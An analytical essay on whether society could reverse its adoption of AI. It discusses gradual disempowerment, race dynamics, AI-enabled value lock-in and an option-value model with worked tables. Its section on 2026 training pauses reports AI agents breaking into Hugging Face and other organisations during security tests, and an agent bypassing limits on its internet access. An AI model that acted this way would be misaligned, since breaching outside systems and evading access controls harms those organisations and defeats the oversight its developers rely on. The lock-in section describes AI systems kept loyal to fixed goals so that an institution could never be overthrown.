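Suppose two law firms use AI for research, and one returns to having its lawyers read the cases. Its advice may improve, but its bills will rise immediately, and clients may not be able to tell that the advice is better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to companies and states. As AI comes to do more work at lower cost than people, a company or state that insists on human work, or on human oversight of AI, bears the extra expense alone. The company then loses customers to its competitors, or the state's economy falls behind those of its rivals. Everyone therefore keeps using AI, even if most would prefer that everyone used less of it. Publishers already face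 a similar choice over Google's AI answers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies need people less, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence. A society that later wanted to change course would then have weaker means of doing so than when it started, a problem that did not arise with railway gauges or leaded petrol.

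The argument's first step is not yet generally true. Most of the companies in McKinsey's survey reported that AI had no effect on their profits, and a company gives up little by abandoning a tool that has earned it nothing. Companies will lose more by withdrawing if the tools improve, which is a reason to expect the pressure to come later.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, because the resulting accidents would mostly happen at home. They compare nuclear weapons, which states raced to build, with nuclear power, where there was no such race. Fear of accidents turned many countries against nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. They acknowledge that the comparison leaves out military AI. It also works better for accidents than for a slow loss of skill, which could go on for years without alarming the public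 as a reactor accident does.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example of a technology that was not a race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is similar, a country could hold back for a few years and catch up. However, the example also supports Kulveit and colleagues' view, because no developed country has chosen to go without electricity. It shows that a country can adopt a technology late, but not that it could give the technology up afterwards.

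RAND suggests that countries that manage AI's risks well might gain a competitive advantage, because a country's gains from AI depend on how much is left after accidents, misuse and disruption. This would weaken the pressure to adopt AI recklessly, but countries would still face pressure to adopt it.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes feedback that strengthens the trend towards AI but none that opposes it, so their society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. He thinks this is unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, and a trend may branch or reverse as a result. He is probably right that people would resist, but they might not succeed, since his own list of the social mechanisms at work includes path dependence and lock-in.

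A national rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of holding back, as it did when all American airlines had to train pilots in simulators. No one can impose such a rule on rival countries, so they would have to agree on one and check that the others were following it.

### The developers' pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause of training, testing and some use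 of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because two leading developers halted work that their rivals were free to continue. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. In February, as the competition argument would predict, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

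The pauses provide almost no evidence about whether society could rely less on AI. They stopped training, tests and some internal use, but as far as the reports show, none removed a service that schools, courts or newspapers already depended on. Italy's month without ChatGPT in 2023 was a better test, although it was short and came early in ChatGPT's adoption.

The companies also had an obvious reason to stop, because their systems had broken into other organisations. An agency whose staff were gradually forgetting how to decide housing cases would have no comparable incident to react to.

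### Goals that AI could preserve

The most far-reaching argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely this is.

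A digital record can survive damage if an institution keeps several copies and always follows the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in 3,400. With five, it is about one in 100,000. An AI system could also hold far more than a written constitution does, including detailed judgements about how the institution's founders would have wanted to handle new cases.

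The institution must also keep acting on those goals. Human officials have aims of their own, and they die and leave their posts to people who think differently. AI officials could avoid both problems if their designers knew how to give them the intended goals. The AI officials' goals might still shift as they learned about a changing world, so before important decisions the institution could start an unused copy of the original system and ask what it would do.

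Finally, the institution must be impossible to overthrow. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could easily watch for rivals and keep spare copies of everything it needed in many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the steps about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about giving AI the right goals and keeping those goals stable.

The argument is mainly about values, but it also matters for knowledge, because an institution afraid of changing its mind could forbid any reasoning that might change it. Finnveden and colleagues mention halting progress in philosophy as an extreme example.

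The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks a government would not need all this technology at the start. If it could make itself secure for 10 years, it could use that time to prepare for the next 20, and those 20 to prepare for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that the variance of the values the future might have will shrink by about a third this century. This is a personal judgement that assumes AGI is likely.

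MacAskill also expects that a dictator with such technology would not have to suppress opposition, because most of the population would be AI systems designed to approve of the regime. This regime would count as locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in, which MacAskill calls the best he knows: a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. It would not count if lock-in required most of those affected to prefer something else.

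In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of the argument. He doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable, since companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members and their values still change a great deal. Software also "consistently rots", even though it does not age. Death may also matter less than MacAskill supposes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if people did not age.

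Much of this dispute is about whether an AI system's goals can be kept separate from what it knows. Old software usually fails because the systems around it have changed, even though its own code is intact. An unused copy of an AI official would have the same problem. Someone would have to tell it what had changed before it could give a useful ruling, and how they explained it might affect the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies in different ways and letting them argue. That would catch some distortions, but nobody has tried it with an institution of any size.

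Hanson also thinks the argument for permanent lock-in depends on one power taking over the world, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill expects lasting control if rivalry between states ends, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control because rivalry continues. Both could happen, one after the other, but the remedies conflict, because a world body strong enough to stop countries racing to adopt AI might be strong enough to entrench itself. Hanson makes this criticism of MacAskill's proposals for limiting competition, and MacAskill himself writes of a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent something worse.

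Some people who take lock-in seriously still consider the idea underdeveloped. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names it as one of the two weakest parts of its author's case that this century could be decisive, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will soon become powerful enough. They argue that AI is limited mainly by the need for experiments, permissions and human cooperation, which it could not remove by improving its own design. They acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself repeatedly. In September 2025, they thought researchers were nowhere near that point. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He has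 an interest in how people see his company's products, and faster research would not by itself create a world government, but the premise is less remote than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

### The value of keeping an option open

These arguments and the replies to them leave open whether AI will be irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how to decide under this kind of uncertainty in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example was whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will later value it. Development removes the option of preserving the area if it turns out to be more valuable than expected. Arrow and Fisher showed that a decision-maker should count the loss of that option against development, even if she is not averse to risk.

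Suppose that adopting AI for some task is worth 10 now. Later it will turn out to be worth either a further 20, with probability 0.7, or −40, with probability 0.3. A society that waits gives up the 10 but finds out which outcome is coming before it commits itself:

| | Now | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 10 | 20 | −40 | 12 |
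| Wait | 0 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Adopt, with an exit that costs 5 | 10 | 20 | −5 | 22.5 |

Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their average make irreversible choices too often. Here the later outcomes average 2, so a planner who used that figure would see a gain of 10 now and 2 later, and no reason to wait.

Adopting with a cheap exit is better than either alternative. It is worth 8.5 more than waiting, so a society could spend up to that amount in advance on training, records and rehearsals to keep the exit cheap. The ranking changes with the assumptions:

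| Change to the example | Adopt irreversibly | Wait | Adopt with an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 22.5 |
| Present benefit is 20 | 22 | 14 | 32.5 |
| Late adopters gain only 15 | 12 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| Exit costs 20 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Exit costs 35 | 12 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Half of bad outcomes go unnoticed | 12 | 8 | 17.25 |

Irreversible adoption is better than waiting once the present benefit exceeds 12. A society that had waited until it was sure encryption would do no harm, for example, would have given up large benefits. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory access for itself, until court rulings and executive action rolled back the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encryption then became the basis of online shopping and banking.

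The loss from exiting may also grow while people are still finding out whether they need to exit. If it starts at 5 and doubles every year, it reaches 40 after three years, the same as the loss from living with the harm. Adoption is then worth 12 again, although nobody has made a new decision. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss from exiting exceeds about 33. This example illustrates Collingridge's dilemma and gives a reason to schedule reviews according to how fast that loss is growing.

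The last row of the table matters most if institutions judge AI with AI. Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If they would still miss half of the bad outcomes, waiting is worth less than adopting the system irreversibly, because they would often delay and then make the same mistake. They would also learn little if everyone waited, so somebody has to try the system first. A trial in a few districts, with independently checked results, would let people learn about the system without committing the rest of the country.

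MacAskill's concern also changes the calculation. Suppose the bad outcome is permanent and causes a loss of 400 instead of 40, and the exit fails one time in ten. Adoption with an exit is then worth about 10.7, less than the 14 from waiting. This is a reason to delay letting AI run the courts, elections or regulators that would have to decide whether to stop using it, but not to delay a translation tool, which carries no loss of that size. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains MacAskill's essay, lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open.
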